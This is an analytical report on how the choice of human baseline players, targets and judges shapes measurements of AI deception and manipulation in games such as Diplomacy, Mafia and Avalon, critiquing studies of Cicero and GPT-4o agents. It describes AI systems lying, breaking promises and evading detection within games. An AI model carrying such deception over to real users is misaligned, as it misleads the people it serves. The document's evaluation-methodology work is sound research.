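# Choosing the human comparison group when testing AI manipulation in strategic games

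## The games, the human roles and the comparison being made

Games that reward lying and bargaining, such as Diplomacy, Mafia and Avalon, let researchers measure how well AI systems manipulate people. The players have clear goals, some of them win by misleading the others, and there is a record of what everyone said and then did. Researchers usually want to know whether the AI deceives or persuades better than a person would in the same position. The answer depends heavily on who is in the human comparison group, which consists of everyone whose play researchers use to judge the AI's play, in whatever role. The same AI system can seem very good at manipulation when compared with newcomers but clumsy when compared with tournament regulars.

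### The games

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each of whom runs one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), 34 provinces on the map count as supply centres, each centre sustains one army or fleet, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. Every turn begins with negotiation, much of it private, in which players may promise anything and don't have to keep their promises. All the players then write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. All units have equal strength, so an attacker can dislodge a defender only if another unit supports the attack instead of moving. The supporting unit may belong to another player. Players therefore need allies to grow, but must eventually turn on them to win outright.

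In one example from the rulebook, Russia falsely tells Germany that the Russian army in Prussia will leave. Germany orders its own army from Berlin into Prussia and its fleet from Kiel into Berlin. Russia's army stays, so both German moves fail and Germany wastes a turn. Players gain more from larger betrayals. Calhamer (1975), the game's designer, advised players in *Introduction to Diplomacy* to make many alliances and to break one only when the attack will overwhelm the victim. If a player with five units takes one from a neighbour with four, the player then leads by six units to three.

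Mafia, also called Werewolf, is a social deduction game in which a secret minority must hide its role from the other players through what it says and how it votes. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) uses a ten-player version with two mafiosi who know each other. Each day, everyone talks for two and a half minutes and votes out one player, whose role is then revealed. Each night, the mafia choose a victim. The townspeople win by voting out both mafiosi, and the mafia win once they make up half of the survivors. If both mafiosi survive the first three votes, they win on the third night, but to survive those votes they have to sound like townspeople. The 12-player Chinese version in *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds special roles such as a seer, who can inspect other players, and wolves may claim to hold these roles.

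*AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Avalon, a game in which players vote on teams for a series of quests. A hidden traitor on a team can make the quest fail by secretly playing a card, and must then explain the failure away. In Secret Hitler, a liberal majority and a hidden fascist minority elect governments that pass policies, and the fascists need liberal votes to get into power.

### Manipulation and its stand-ins

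Manipulation means changing what another player believes or does by deceptive or hidden means. Scholars disagree about what else the word should require. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sorted earlier definitions by whether they involve an incentive to influence someone, an intent to do so, covertness and harm. They found no consensus among the definitions and serious difficulties in measuring each of the four criteria.

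Intent is the hardest condition to apply when one of the players is a machine. Saad and colleagues define deception as intentionally leading a target to a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, dropped the requirement of intent and counted any systematic production of false beliefs that serves some outcome other than the truth. This looser definition is better for comparing people with AI systems, because researchers can use it without first settling whether an AI system believes anything. Neither definition covers honest persuasion. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat manipulation as the part of persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning.

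Nobody can observe a changed belief directly, so studies rely on stand-ins. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, used four of them in 24 Diplomacy games between people and Cicero, the system that Meta built in 2022 and that had ranked in the top 10% of regular players in an online league:

- Lies: people marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral.
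- Perceived lies: people marked each message they received as true or false.
- Broken commitments: a program extracted the moves that a player promised in a message and checked them against the orders the player then submitted. A promised move missing from the orders counted as broken.
- Persuasion success rate: players entered their planned moves before the talking began. An attempt succeeded if the suggested move appeared in the other player's final orders and had been absent from that player's plan.

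These measures can give conflicting results for the same games. People suspected a lie in 14.4% of the messages they got from Cicero and 7.1% of those from other people, which would suggest that Cicero lied more. Yet people broke a commitment in 1.5% of their messages to other people, while Cicero did so in only 0.76% of its messages to people. Both measures are unreliable. The human players spotted just five of the 45 lies they told one another, and only about half of the broken commitments that the program flagged in a checked sample were real. The lie labels can't resolve the conflict, because only the human players labelled the messages they sent. The persuasion measure was more accurate, with about four in five flagged cases correct, but it also counts honest advice that happened to be good.

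In social deduction games, researchers more often count wins or check whether the hidden players escaped detection. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of the game Among Us, refers to a related measure called Deception Elo, a chess-style rating of how well a player deceives. Some analyses treat everything a mafioso says as a lie. Cui and colleagues warn against this because a wolf may tell the truth and an honest villager may be wrong.

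Counting manipulation attempts also does not show whether they succeed. Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 people in three countries either talk with Google's Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, finance or health, or read information cards. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Similarly, a Diplomacy player may lie constantly but rarely deceive the other players.

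### Baseline players, targets and judges

Researchers compare the AI's success at manipulating others with that of human baseline players. Targets are the players the AI or the baseline players try to deceive or persuade. Judges do not play, but read transcripts afterwards and guess who lied or who belonged to the mafia. The judge is often a language model rather than a person.

One person can hold several of these roles. Everyone Wongkamjan and colleagues recruited was a baseline player when sending a message and a target when receiving one. That saves money, but researchers who recruit stronger players to get a harder baseline also get targets who are harder to fool.

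Judges differ from targets in ways that affect the result. A target can ask questions, remembers earlier betrayals and loses the game by guessing wrong, while a judge only reads the text. Cui and colleagues gave five language models single remarks from AI-only Werewolf games, along with a few labelled examples. The models identified the speaker's side correctly 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This measures how well a reader can identify a speaker's side from a single remark. A villager in the game would have had the whole conversation and the voting record, but would also have faced four opponents trying to mislead everyone.

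### The difference to estimate

With the roles separated, the quantity that a study should estimate is a difference between two success rates:

D(H, T, I) = S(AI against T under I) − S(H against T under I)

S is the rate of success on the chosen stand-in, H is the group of baseline players, and T is the group of targets. I covers the rules and incentives, including the time limit, the pay and what the players know about who else is in the game. A positive D means the AI manipulates these targets better than these baseline players do. T and I have to be the same in both terms. If the baseline players faced easier targets than the AI did, or cared less about winning, D would reflect those differences as well as skill at manipulation.

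A small example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the choice of people. Suppose that these are persuasion success rates in some game:

| Who tries to persuade | Newcomers as targets | Experienced players as targets |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 30% | 8% |
| Newcomers as baseline players | 20% | 12% |
| Experienced players as baseline players | 40% | 25% |

The AI system is the same in all three of these comparisons. With newcomers in both human roles, D is 30 − 20, so the AI leads by 10 percentage points. If the baseline players are experienced and the targets are still newcomers, D is 30 − 40, so the AI trails by 10 points. If the baseline players are newcomers and the targets are experienced, D is 8 − 12, so the AI trails by 4 points.

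Changing the targets can reverse the result only if tougher targets reduce the AI's success more than the baseline players' success. This might happen if experienced players recognise machine-written messages and stop trusting them. If tougher targets reduced everyone's success by the same number of points, D would not change. When the condition holds, the result also depends on the mix of targets. If a share p of all attempts goes to experienced targets, the lead over newcomers is 10(1 − p) − 4p, or 10 − 14p, which falls to zero when p is about 0.71. Two studies could therefore recruit from the same forum and reach opposite conclusions because one attracted more experienced players.

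Real data show a milder version of the same effect. In the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, people succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts to persuade people, so D was about −10 points. With copies of Cicero as the targets, people succeeded 8.6% of the time and Cicero 7.0%. Cicero's deficit shrinks to 1.6 points, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size, and someone who saw only these figures would call the contest roughly even. Nationality can matter as well as skill. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and cautioned that results from one region may not carry over to another.

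### Mixed, separate and archived games

In mixed games, people and AI systems play in the same game. This design comes closest to estimating D, because the AI and the baseline players have the same targets and rules. But players choose whom to approach, and good ones look for weak opponents. Calhamer suggested including a small flaw in every offer of alliance, since an opponent who fails to mention it is probably inexperienced and vulnerable to attack. An AI system and a human expert may therefore target different people in the same game.

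The targets may also work out which player is the machine. Wongkamjan and colleagues told participants beforehand that an AI was playing and asked them to guess which player it was. The F-score of their guesses, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, averaged 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end. Cicero's low persuasion rate may therefore reflect reluctance to help a known bot as well as weak persuasion. A study of covert manipulation should hide the AI's presence from the targets as far as research ethics allow, while a study of openly labelled AI agents should disclose it.

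In separate games, people play only people and AI systems play only AI systems, and researchers compare the two sets. This design is easy to run at scale and shows how each population behaves among its own kind, but it cannot yield D because the targets change along with the manipulator. In the Cicero figures, Cicero's success rate against other Ciceros was 7.0% and people's success rate against other people was 21.1%, a gap of 14.1 points. The gap was 10.2 points when both had human targets, so changing the targets accounts for an error of 3.9 points.

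The error can also favour the AI. According to *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, earlier studies found that reasoning models often deceive well but are worse at detecting deception. Such a model would look like an excellent liar in AI-only games partly because the other players are poor at spotting lies. Having one judge read both the human and AI transcripts puts them on the same scale, but the result then measures success at fooling that judge.

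Archived games are records of earlier human games that researchers reuse as the human side of a comparison, as Kao and colleagues did when they compared new AI-only Mafia games with old human ones. Archives are cheap and can be very large; Meta gave Wongkamjan and colleagues access to more than 40,000 online Diplomacy games. But H, T and I are already fixed, so researchers cannot put the AI in front of those targets, raise the pay or ask a player what a message was meant to achieve. They usually cannot calculate a persuasion success rate either, because that requires a record of what each player planned before the conversation. Archives can support a description of how people lied and how often they got caught under the conditions of the original games.

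AI-only games are even weaker evidence of how AI differs from humans. Cui and colleagues analysed 5,404 remarks from 150 Werewolf games among 12 models and found that wolves used more words of both certainty and uncertainty than villagers did. Without human players for comparison, they could not attribute the pattern to AI, because human wolves may talk the same way.

### Which people for which question

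"Better than humans" can mean better than an ordinary person, an experienced player or the best players alive. Each meaning requires different baseline players, and studies of other AI abilities provide examples to follow for all three.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose representing the ordinary person with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, and scoring an AI system by the percentage of that sample it outperforms. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that a sample of the whole world population would include babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, and so might set a lower bar for AI than educated, healthy adults would. Strategic games add another problem, because most people have never played them. Someone who has just learned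 how support works in Diplomacy may fail to persuade an ally simply because the proposed move makes no sense. Practice games before the test would reduce that problem without turning the participants into experts.

Experienced players are a suitable comparison group for testing whether an AI system matches skilled people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, notes that expert performance often serves as the threshold for high competence. It asks for the number of human participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them, and, for experts, their field and their education or professional experience. A game study could similarly report how many games each person has played, at what rating and in which variant, since "experienced" alone could describe anyone from a person who has played Mafia on ten casual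 evenings to a league champion.

*TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at AI research, shows one way to compare an AI with the best humans. It recruited 24 people with directly relevant experience, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the bar. Using that rule for games would be risky. Burnell and colleagues observe that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify, and in a seven-player game the top score in a small sample may reflect a lucky alliance more than skill. It is safer to choose the best players by their past record and count all their games in the study, including losses.

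The choice of targets is separate and depends on whom the AI might mislead. For example, a study of fraud against the public could use professional negotiators as baseline players but would still need ordinary people as targets.

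## Crowdworkers, students and other easily recruited players

Researchers who need human players quickly often turn to students, volunteers or crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through websites such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. These players are cheap to recruit, but researchers seldom know how well they play or how hard they try. Kao and colleagues compared AI agents with crowdworkers and concluded that language models deceive better than people in Mafia. The crowdworkers' games differed from the AI games in so many other ways that the comparison cannot support this conclusion.

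### GPT-4o and the archived Mafia games

Kao and colleagues had copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o play 35 games of Mafia with one another and compared these with 28 archived games among Mechanical Turk workers. They deleted the announcements that revealed the roles of players who had been voted out. GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, then read the transcripts and guessed which two players were mafia. It judged each game several times, with the transcript cut off after day 1, after day 2 and so on. The less often it identified the mafia, the better the researchers rated the deception.

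Overall, the judge named at least one mafioso in 52.27% of the AI transcripts and 58.62% of the human ones. The counts below are calculated from the percentages the researchers reported for each day.

| Transcript up to | At least one mafioso named, AI games | At least one mafioso named, human games | Both named, AI games | Both named, human games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) | 0 of 35 | 3 of 28 |
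| Day 2 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) | 3 of 35 | 3 of 28 |
| Day 3 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) | 4 of 32 | 4 of 23 |
| Day 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 2 of 9 | 1 of 8 |

The overall gap of 6.4 percentage points is small enough to be due to chance, and part of it comes from game size. The AI games always had ten players, while the human games averaged 9.46, and it is easier to guess the mafia in a smaller group. In the researchers' simulation, random guessing found at least one mafioso in 37.77% of the AI games and 40.29% of the human games. The judge beat chance by 14.5 points on the AI games and 18.3 points on the human games, which leaves a gap of 3.8 points.

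Kao and colleagues describe their result as consistent regardless of the day, but on day 4 the order reverses on both measures. Few games lasted that long, so the reversal may be chance. On day 1 the judge did worse than random guessing on the AI games, so it apparently got nothing useful from the agents' first round of talk.

### The people in the archive

The human games come from *Putting the Con in Context* (Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero, 2022), a study of whether software could identify the mafia from their language alone. The researchers recruited 460 English speakers in the United States through Mechanical Turk. Each worker watched a video about the rules and had to pass a quiz before entering a waiting room, where the game software assigned everyone a false name and a role. Workers didn't need any experience with Mafia, and there was no practice game. The pay was flat, and eliminated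 workers went straight to the end of the task to collect it.

The final archive has 44 games, 421 players and 2,162 messages, or about 49 messages per game. Kao and colleagues dropped 16 of the games, over a third, because people had failed to vote or had technical problems. This seems to have removed the games with the fewest messages. The 28 remaining games average 72.5 messages, or 2,030 in all. If both teams counted messages the same way, the 16 dropped games averaged only about eight.

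The remaining players still seem to have talked less than people in other Mafia studies. Each wrote about eight messages per game. In *Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025), people wrote about 15 each, even though the day lasted two minutes instead of two and a half. Those games had slightly fewer players, so each person had more room to speak, but that can hardly explain why they wrote almost twice as many messages.

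The results also suggest that the townspeople, whom Ibraheem and colleagues call bystanders, were weak opponents. The mafia won about 67% of the games, twice as many as the bystanders. If ten people, two of them mafiosi, started with a night and then eliminated someone at random every day, the mafia would win about 70% of the time. The crowdworkers' votes were therefore hardly better than random, and a mafioso needed little skill at deception to survive them.

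Silence is harder to interpret, because the rules can explain much of what looks like boredom. Of the 421 players, 72 never wrote anything, and 69 of those were bystanders. The instructions describe the night first, and the games appear to have started at night. If so, the first victim in each of the 44 games was a bystander who left before the public discussion opened. That accounts for 44 of the silent bystanders and leaves 25 who could have spoken but did not.

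Whatever its cause, the silence made the human mafia easier to find. Ibraheem and colleagues left silent players out of their tests because such players are easy to classify without considering language. About eight people spoke in an average game, and nearly every mafioso was among them. Someone who guessed two names at random from eight speakers would find at least one of two mafiosi 46% of the time. Kao and colleagues used a chance rate of about 40% for the human games because they calculated it over all the players. The six-point difference is about as large as the gap between the AI and human transcripts that they attributed to better deception. Their sample already excluded some of the quietest games, so the true effect may be smaller.

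The order of the phases matters too. The GPT-4o games began with a day, so every agent could speak before anyone died. If the human games began with a night, one player was already known to be innocent in the day 1 transcripts, since the mafia never kill their own. In a ten-player game, ruling out that player raises the chance of a lucky guess from 38% to 42%.

The language of human mafiosi held real but weak clues for the models of the time. Ibraheem and colleagues trained small language models on 39 of the games and had them rank the speakers in the other five by suspicion. The best model put the true mafia near the top of the list, while random ranking would have put them in the middle. In the five games that the researchers labelled by hand, mafiosi mentioned other players about twice as often as bystanders did. But when the models had to assign each speaker a role, the best were right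 74% of the time, which is no better than calling everyone a bystander.

### Message length

The AI transcripts are much longer than the human ones. People averaged 5.93 words per message, while the agents averaged 109.98 and sent almost four times as many messages. An AI game therefore contains roughly 29,500 words, compared with about 430 in a human game. At two and a half minutes per day, the agents produced some 3,700 words a minute, many times faster than anyone can read.

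Kao and colleagues considered the possibility that GPT-4-Turbo had lost track of such long texts. They argued that the extra text must have helped the judge, because it became more accurate as it received more days of a game. This is reasonable, but accuracy could rise even if the additional talk made the judge's work harder, because each extra day also adds votes and another night victim who must be innocent. By day 4 of an AI game, three players have died at night. A judge that only crossed them off would find at least one mafioso 52% of the time, up from 38% on day 1.

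Comparing the days does not separate the effect of message length from that of the other evidence. A better test would keep the day fixed and shorten the messages. For example, researchers could have a model condense each one to six words and then run the judge again. If the judge then found the AI mafia much more easily, their wordiness had been hiding them.

Such brevity is normal in a fast group chat and does not by itself show that the crowdworkers were bored. People in Eckhaus and colleagues' games averaged just under four words per message, yet they talked a good deal. The agent was told to write short, casual messages, and its software delayed each one by one second per word to imitate typing. Kao and colleagues adapted the same agent design, but their agents' messages were far longer. With that typing delay, a 110-word message would take nearly two minutes of a two-and-a-half-minute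 day, so the agents achieved their low detection rate with a style of play that is physically impossible for people.

The agents also benefited from all being copies of one model. A GPT-4o mafioso plays among GPT-4o bystanders whose messages are just as long and analytical. In one example, the judge suspected a bystander called Ronny partly because Ronny had hinted that other players were steering the conversation, which the judge considered a typical mafia tactic. Kao and colleagues interpret the mistake as evidence that the mafia agents deceive well by acting like bystanders, but it could equally be evidence that the bystander agents act like mafia. The same mafioso might stand out immediately among people who write four-word messages.

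The study shows that GPT-4-Turbo found the mafia slightly less often in one kind of transcript. This does not establish that GPT-4o was a skilled deceiver, or that disengaged people caused the difference. Several possible explanations have nothing to do with skill, and replacing a human mafioso with an AI agent in otherwise identical human games would remove most of them.

### Archived games in the training data

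An archive creates another problem if it was in the training data of the model being tested or the judge. Ibraheem and colleagues published their games in 2022, and anyone can download them. OpenAI released GPT-4-Turbo in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024. Companies train language models on huge amounts of public text, so the training data for either model may include the human games but cannot include the new AI games.

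This matters most for the judge. A judge that had memorized who was mafia in a game would identify the human mafia more often without detecting any deception. The human players would then look like worse liars, and the AI agents would look better by comparison. Even a judge that hadn't memorized the roles might interpret familiar text more easily. A player model that had seen the archive might have learned which excuses worked on these crowdworkers, giving it an unfair advantage in new games against similar people.

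The judge probably had not memorized all the roles, because it named both mafiosi in only 11 of 87 human transcripts. Partial familiarity with the games is harder to rule out. Researchers can give the model the opening of a game and check whether it continues with the real messages, though a model may have learned from a text it cannot reproduce. They can also change the players' names and see whether accuracy drops. Using unpublished human games is safest. Published archives become riskier over time because each new model may have trained on everything released before it.

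The sample messages that Ibraheem and colleagues printed are from November 2018, four years before ChatGPT, so they have the advantage that people almost certainly wrote them without a chatbot's help.

### Live games with people

AI looks less impressive when its targets are people playing in the game. *Secret Robot* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, had people play Avalon on a website with AI agents. It randomly assigned games to three conditions, which varied how many members of the evil team were AI agents. Evil teams that included AI agents did far worse than all-human ones, and teams of one person and one AI agent did especially badly. The published abstract doesn't give win rates, name the model or say what kind of people took part, so it supports the direction of the result but not its size.

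Random assignment makes this a better design than a comparison with archived games, because the players in every condition came from the same pool. But it measures something different from what Kao and colleagues measured. An evil Avalon player has to decide when to sabotage a quest and how to vote without getting in a partner's way. The mixed teams may have done poorly because the person and the AI agent coordinated badly, even if the agent lied convincingly. The thesis is therefore evidence against the claim that AI plays the deceptive side better than people, but it doesn't show that AI agents tell worse lies.

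Eckhaus and colleagues put one AI agent into each of their Mafia games of seven to twelve players. They ran 21 games using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with 64 people who played 2.25 games each on average. They later added 12 games using the larger Llama 3.3 70B, for a total of 33 games and 93 people. The agent won about as often as people did, both as a mafioso and as a bystander.

Equal win rates are weak evidence here because Mafia is a team game. When the agent was one of two mafiosi, its human partner won or lost with it, so the same result counted once for the AI and once for the humans. When the agent was a bystander, it was one voter among several, so it could play poorly and still win with good teammates. It would be more informative to compare games in which the agent was a mafioso with games in which all the mafiosi were people. *Secret Robot* comes close to this comparison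 for Avalon.

These mixed games better show whether people notice the AI. The players knew that one of them was an AI agent, and after each game they guessed which one. With the 8B model, 59.6% guessed correctly. With the 70B model, only 14.86% did, almost exactly the 14.92% expected from random guessing. A simple statistical classifier could still separate the agent's messages from people's almost perfectly for both models, so the text contained cues that people playing a fast game failed to use. The same recruits can therefore be wary of one model and oblivious to another. In a study of manipulation, a change in the AI's success may come from how well it passes for human as well as from its arguments.

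It is less clear who these people were. Eckhaus and colleagues report that all of them spoke fluent English, some as a second language, but not how they were recruited or whether they knew one another. This could matter a great deal in a game about lying, because friends may know how someone usually writes and notice when a joke sounds forced. Players have no such history with an AI agent. Friends may also bring grudges or alliances from earlier games. The researchers gave everyone a new name in every game, which makes players harder to recognise, but friends could still recognise each other's sense of humour.

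Bringing people to a laboratory gives researchers more control. An experimenter in the room can see whether people are paying attention and whether they have a chatbot open. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025), three people at a time played six-player Avalon with three AI agents on the good side. The researchers ran two groups at once so that participants would believe they were all in one game, but some still realised they were talking to machines. The study tests how well AI detects deception and gives little evidence about how well it deceives, though the method would work for either.

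### Crowdworkers who use chatbots

Researchers who recruit online now need to check for chatbots. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They suspected 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk participants of using a chatbot to write answers. All participants had approval rates above 98% for their earlier work, so a good record did not rule out chatbot use.

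The researchers flagged participants for suspected AI use if they copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. They could not confirm who had used it, and their rule cannot distinguish someone who polished a sentence with a chatbot from someone who let it do everything. Even so, 38.8% of the Mechanical Turk participants admitted using AI. In addition, 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none of the Prolific participants, so some may have been working together or holding several accounts.

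The suspected chatbot users on both websites also paid less attention. A simple question about a paragraph they had just read was answered correctly by 67.4% of them, compared with 90.9% of everyone else. Xu and Malkin found that current chatbots answered the question correctly, so the people who failed probably clicked an answer without reading. A quiz on the rules of Mafia would catch some careless players, but a worker who gives the quiz to a chatbot will pass.

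When players in the human baseline use chatbots, the measured difference between AI and people shrinks. Suppose that a share q of these players let a chatbot play for them, and that the chatbot manipulates exactly as well as the AI system being tested. The measured difference is then (1 − q) times the true difference. If the AI's real lead is 10 percentage points, a sample with 8% chatbot users would show a lead of 9.2 points. A sample with 83.7% would show 1.6 points, and the researchers might conclude that AI and people manipulate equally well. Chatbot use among the targets would cause further errors, because the AI would sometimes be trying to persuade a chatbot instead of a person.

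Using a chatbot is harder in a fast game than in a survey. In a two-minute round of Mafia, copying the conversation into a chatbot and pasting back a reply takes time, and the other players might notice. Diplomacy is much easier to delegate to a chatbot because it has long private negotiations. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes the more serious possibility that participants delegate an entire study to an AI agent that operates the web browser. Xu and Malkin found no such agents among their participants, but they collected their data before these tools became widely available.

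Simple measures to stop participants from using AI have had mixed results. On Prolific, the researchers asked 50 people to avoid AI and none were flagged, compared with 4 of the 50 they didn't ask. The numbers are too small to prove that asking works, but asking is easy. When the researchers blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of participants gave useless answers and 13.7% sent no keystroke data, apparently because they had tampered with the page. A game study would do better to allow pasting, record it along with keystroke timing, and decide which players to exclude before looking at the results.

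Amazon set 30 September 2026 as the date for permanently closing Mechanical Turk, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* (2026). Researchers who want to repeat the comparison by Kao and colleagues with new human games will have to recruit elsewhere. If they get a different result, they will not be able to tell whether it came from the newer AI or from the different people.

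### Students and other adults

Students are the usual alternative because university researchers can get them to play in person. They may differ from other adults in age, education and familiarity with party games, and students from the same course are likely to know one another. Any of these could affect how well they lie or how readily they believe a lie. None of the Mafia and Avalon studies here compares students with other adults, so their results cannot show whether students deceive differently.

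A pilot study by Xu and Malkin shows how such a comparison can go wrong. They had 88 student volunteers fill in a survey in person and randomly told some of them to use a chatbot. They had hoped to use the results to train a detector for online surveys, but the students behaved too differently from online workers. Online participants often browsed other websites during the survey, but the students did not. Some students also pasted in chatbot answers several paragraphs long, which were easy to spot. The difference might be due to the students themselves, the supervised room or the instruction to use a chatbot.

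A Mafia study that compared students in a laboratory with crowdworkers at home would have the same problem. If the students lied more convincingly, it might be because they were paying closer attention. To isolate the effect of being a student, researchers would need to recruit both groups for the same setting, mix them in the same games and assign the mafia roles at random. They could then compare student mafiosi with other adult mafiosi facing the same kinds of targets. Without such a test, researchers can only guess whether an AI that outperforms students would also outperform adults in general.

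## Players from an online Diplomacy league

People who join an online Diplomacy league already know the rules and play because they like the game, so they are a more demanding comparison group than crowdworkers who have just watched a video about it. Meta tested Cicero against such players in 2022. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues reported in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) that Cicero averaged more than twice the score of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Cicero was clearly above average in this league, but the doubling follows from how the league divides the score, and the top-10% ranking depends on how many games someone must play to count as a participant.

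### The league and its members

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of a "blitz" league on webDiplomacy.net. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and games lasted at most two hours. Everyone played anonymously, and nobody told the 82 human opponents that an AI system was in their games. Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game.

Each game stopped at the end of the game year 1908. The league then divided the score by the sum-of-squares rule, under which a player with c supply centres gets

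score = c² / (sum of the squares of all seven players' centres)

If a game ends with the players holding 12, 10, 6, 4, 2, 0 and 0 centres, the squares of those numbers add up to 300. The leader gets 144/300, or 48%, and the runner-up gets 33%. The leader has only 35% of the centres, so the rule rewards being ahead, and an outright win earns the whole score.

The league was less than two months old when Cicero joined. Markus Zijlstra, who ran it with Karthik Konath, described it that autumn in the hobby magazine Diplomacy World (2022). Anyone could join, either through a Discord server or by following a link on the webDiplomacy forum shortly before a game, and people could leave by not turning up again. The server had over 200 members, who had finished more than 50 games in about two and a half months. At that pace the league would have held around 40 games during Cicero's eight weeks, so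 Cicero probably played in most of them. There may be few all-human games from those weeks to show how the same people scored without it.

Zijlstra and Konath also co-wrote the Cicero paper. MetaAI_Official, the account that Meta's researchers used to answer questions on Reddit, credited Zijlstra with getting people to play lots of games and making sure there was a good balance. The research team therefore had some influence over who played, though this doesn't mean that the organisers picked weak opponents.

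When a Reddit user asked how the team had made sure that Cicero faced a mix of skill levels, MetaAI_Official replied that the league included new players and people who had done well in other tournaments. One opponent, who claimed to be a poor player and to have outscored Cicero in two games out of three, thought that the range of skill was wide but that nobody was a top player. The same person later added that some of the people who had helped design and test the format were pretty good. These are one person's impressions, but the researchers published no skill ratings for the 82 opponents to check them against.

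Meta recruited more deliberately for another tournament on the same site, this one using the version of Diplomacy without messages. According to the forum announcement, *Paid Tournament Through Meta, Signups Open*, the researchers particularly wanted experienced players, who had to register with a contractor called Appen and would earn about $15 an hour. Formal recruitment can exclude players for reasons unrelated to their skill at Diplomacy. One forum member asked whether Appen was still unable to hire people living in California.

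### What fast games favour

According to the North American Diplomacy Federation's *diplostrats features new webdip interface*, five minutes is a third of the usual negotiation time in live games. Zijlstra argued that five minutes is enough because players type instead of talking. In person, a conversation takes up both players' full attention, but in a text game a player can write to one neighbour while waiting for another to reply.

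Five-minute turns suit a computer even better than they suit people. The researchers ran a separate machine for Cicero's conversation with each opponent and another to update its moves, which let it answer most messages within 15 to 30 seconds. A person who divides five minutes equally among six opponents has 50 seconds for each, including time to read their messages and enter orders.

Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On the Diplomacy AI* (2022) that online players tend to write at length to their allies and curtly to those they plan to attack, so a system that can send everyone detailed messages throughout the game looks like a promising ally to all of them. He did not expect Cicero to do well at a world championship with full-length turns. Bakhtin and colleagues thought time pressure might have kept people from becoming suspicious of Cicero's mistakes, and they suggested longer negotiations as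 a harder test. The league result is therefore evidence about Diplomacy with five-minute turns, and Cicero might have done much worse against the same people in a slower game.

The format also affects which people take part. Zijlstra described blitz games as full of betrayals, with few long alliances. He thought anonymity was partly responsible, because players could betray someone without fearing revenge in a later game. The early finish and the scoring rule also encouraged betrayal. He warned that people who favour long-term alliances would probably not enjoy the format. This is a serious gap for a study of manipulation, because the people best at building trust over a long game and then exploiting it had a reason to stay away.

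The membership of such leagues also changes. By February 2024, edwardzachary was inviting people on the webDiplomacy forum to weekly blitz games on another community's Discord server (*Friday Blitz Games*, 2024). Researchers who repeated Meta's test there would get the same format but probably a different mix of players.

### Why 12.4% is not a baseline

Cicero averaged 25.8% across the 40 games, and its opponents averaged 12.4%. The second number may look like a measurement of human skill, but it follows directly from the first. The seven scores in a game always add up to 100%, so if one player averages s, the other six must average

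(100% − s) / 6

Cicero averaged 25.8%, so its six opponents averaged 74.2/6, or 12.4%. This would be true whether the opponents were beginners or world champions. Any player who averages more than 25% scores more than twice as much as the average opponent, because the other six share less than 75% and so average less than 12.5%. Meta AI's public page about Cicero repeated the claim that it scored more than double its opponents' average, but this only means that Cicero averaged over 25%.

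The equal share, 100/7 or 14.3%, is a better reference point because it has to be the average score per game in a league where only people play. Cicero scored 1.8 times that.

The equal share also makes the comparison fairer. Cicero always faced six people, while each of its opponents faced five people and Cicero. An average league member in Cicero's seat would also have faced six people and could have expected 14.3%. Cicero's lead over an average member is therefore 11.5 percentage points, compared with the 13.4 points between the two published averages. This lead is in territory, which players can win through good tactics as well as manipulation.

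The equal share doesn't measure how strong the league's players were. If several champions had joined, Cicero's score would probably have fallen, but the equal share would still have been 14.3%. A score of 25.8% in this league therefore can't be compared with the same score in another league.

### Cicero's rank under different entry rules

The supplement to the Cicero paper (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) lists the average score and number of games for Cicero and each of the 82 people, counting only games that included Cicero. The ranks below are recalculated from that list.

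| Minimum games played | People included | People with a higher average than Cicero | Cicero's rank | Rank as a share of all competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 9 | 10th of 83 | 12.0% |
| 2 | 45 | 3 | 4th of 46 | 8.7% |
| 3 | 33 | 2 | 3rd of 34 | 8.8% |
| 4 | 23 | 2 | 3rd of 24 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 18 | 1 | 2nd of 19 | 10.5% |

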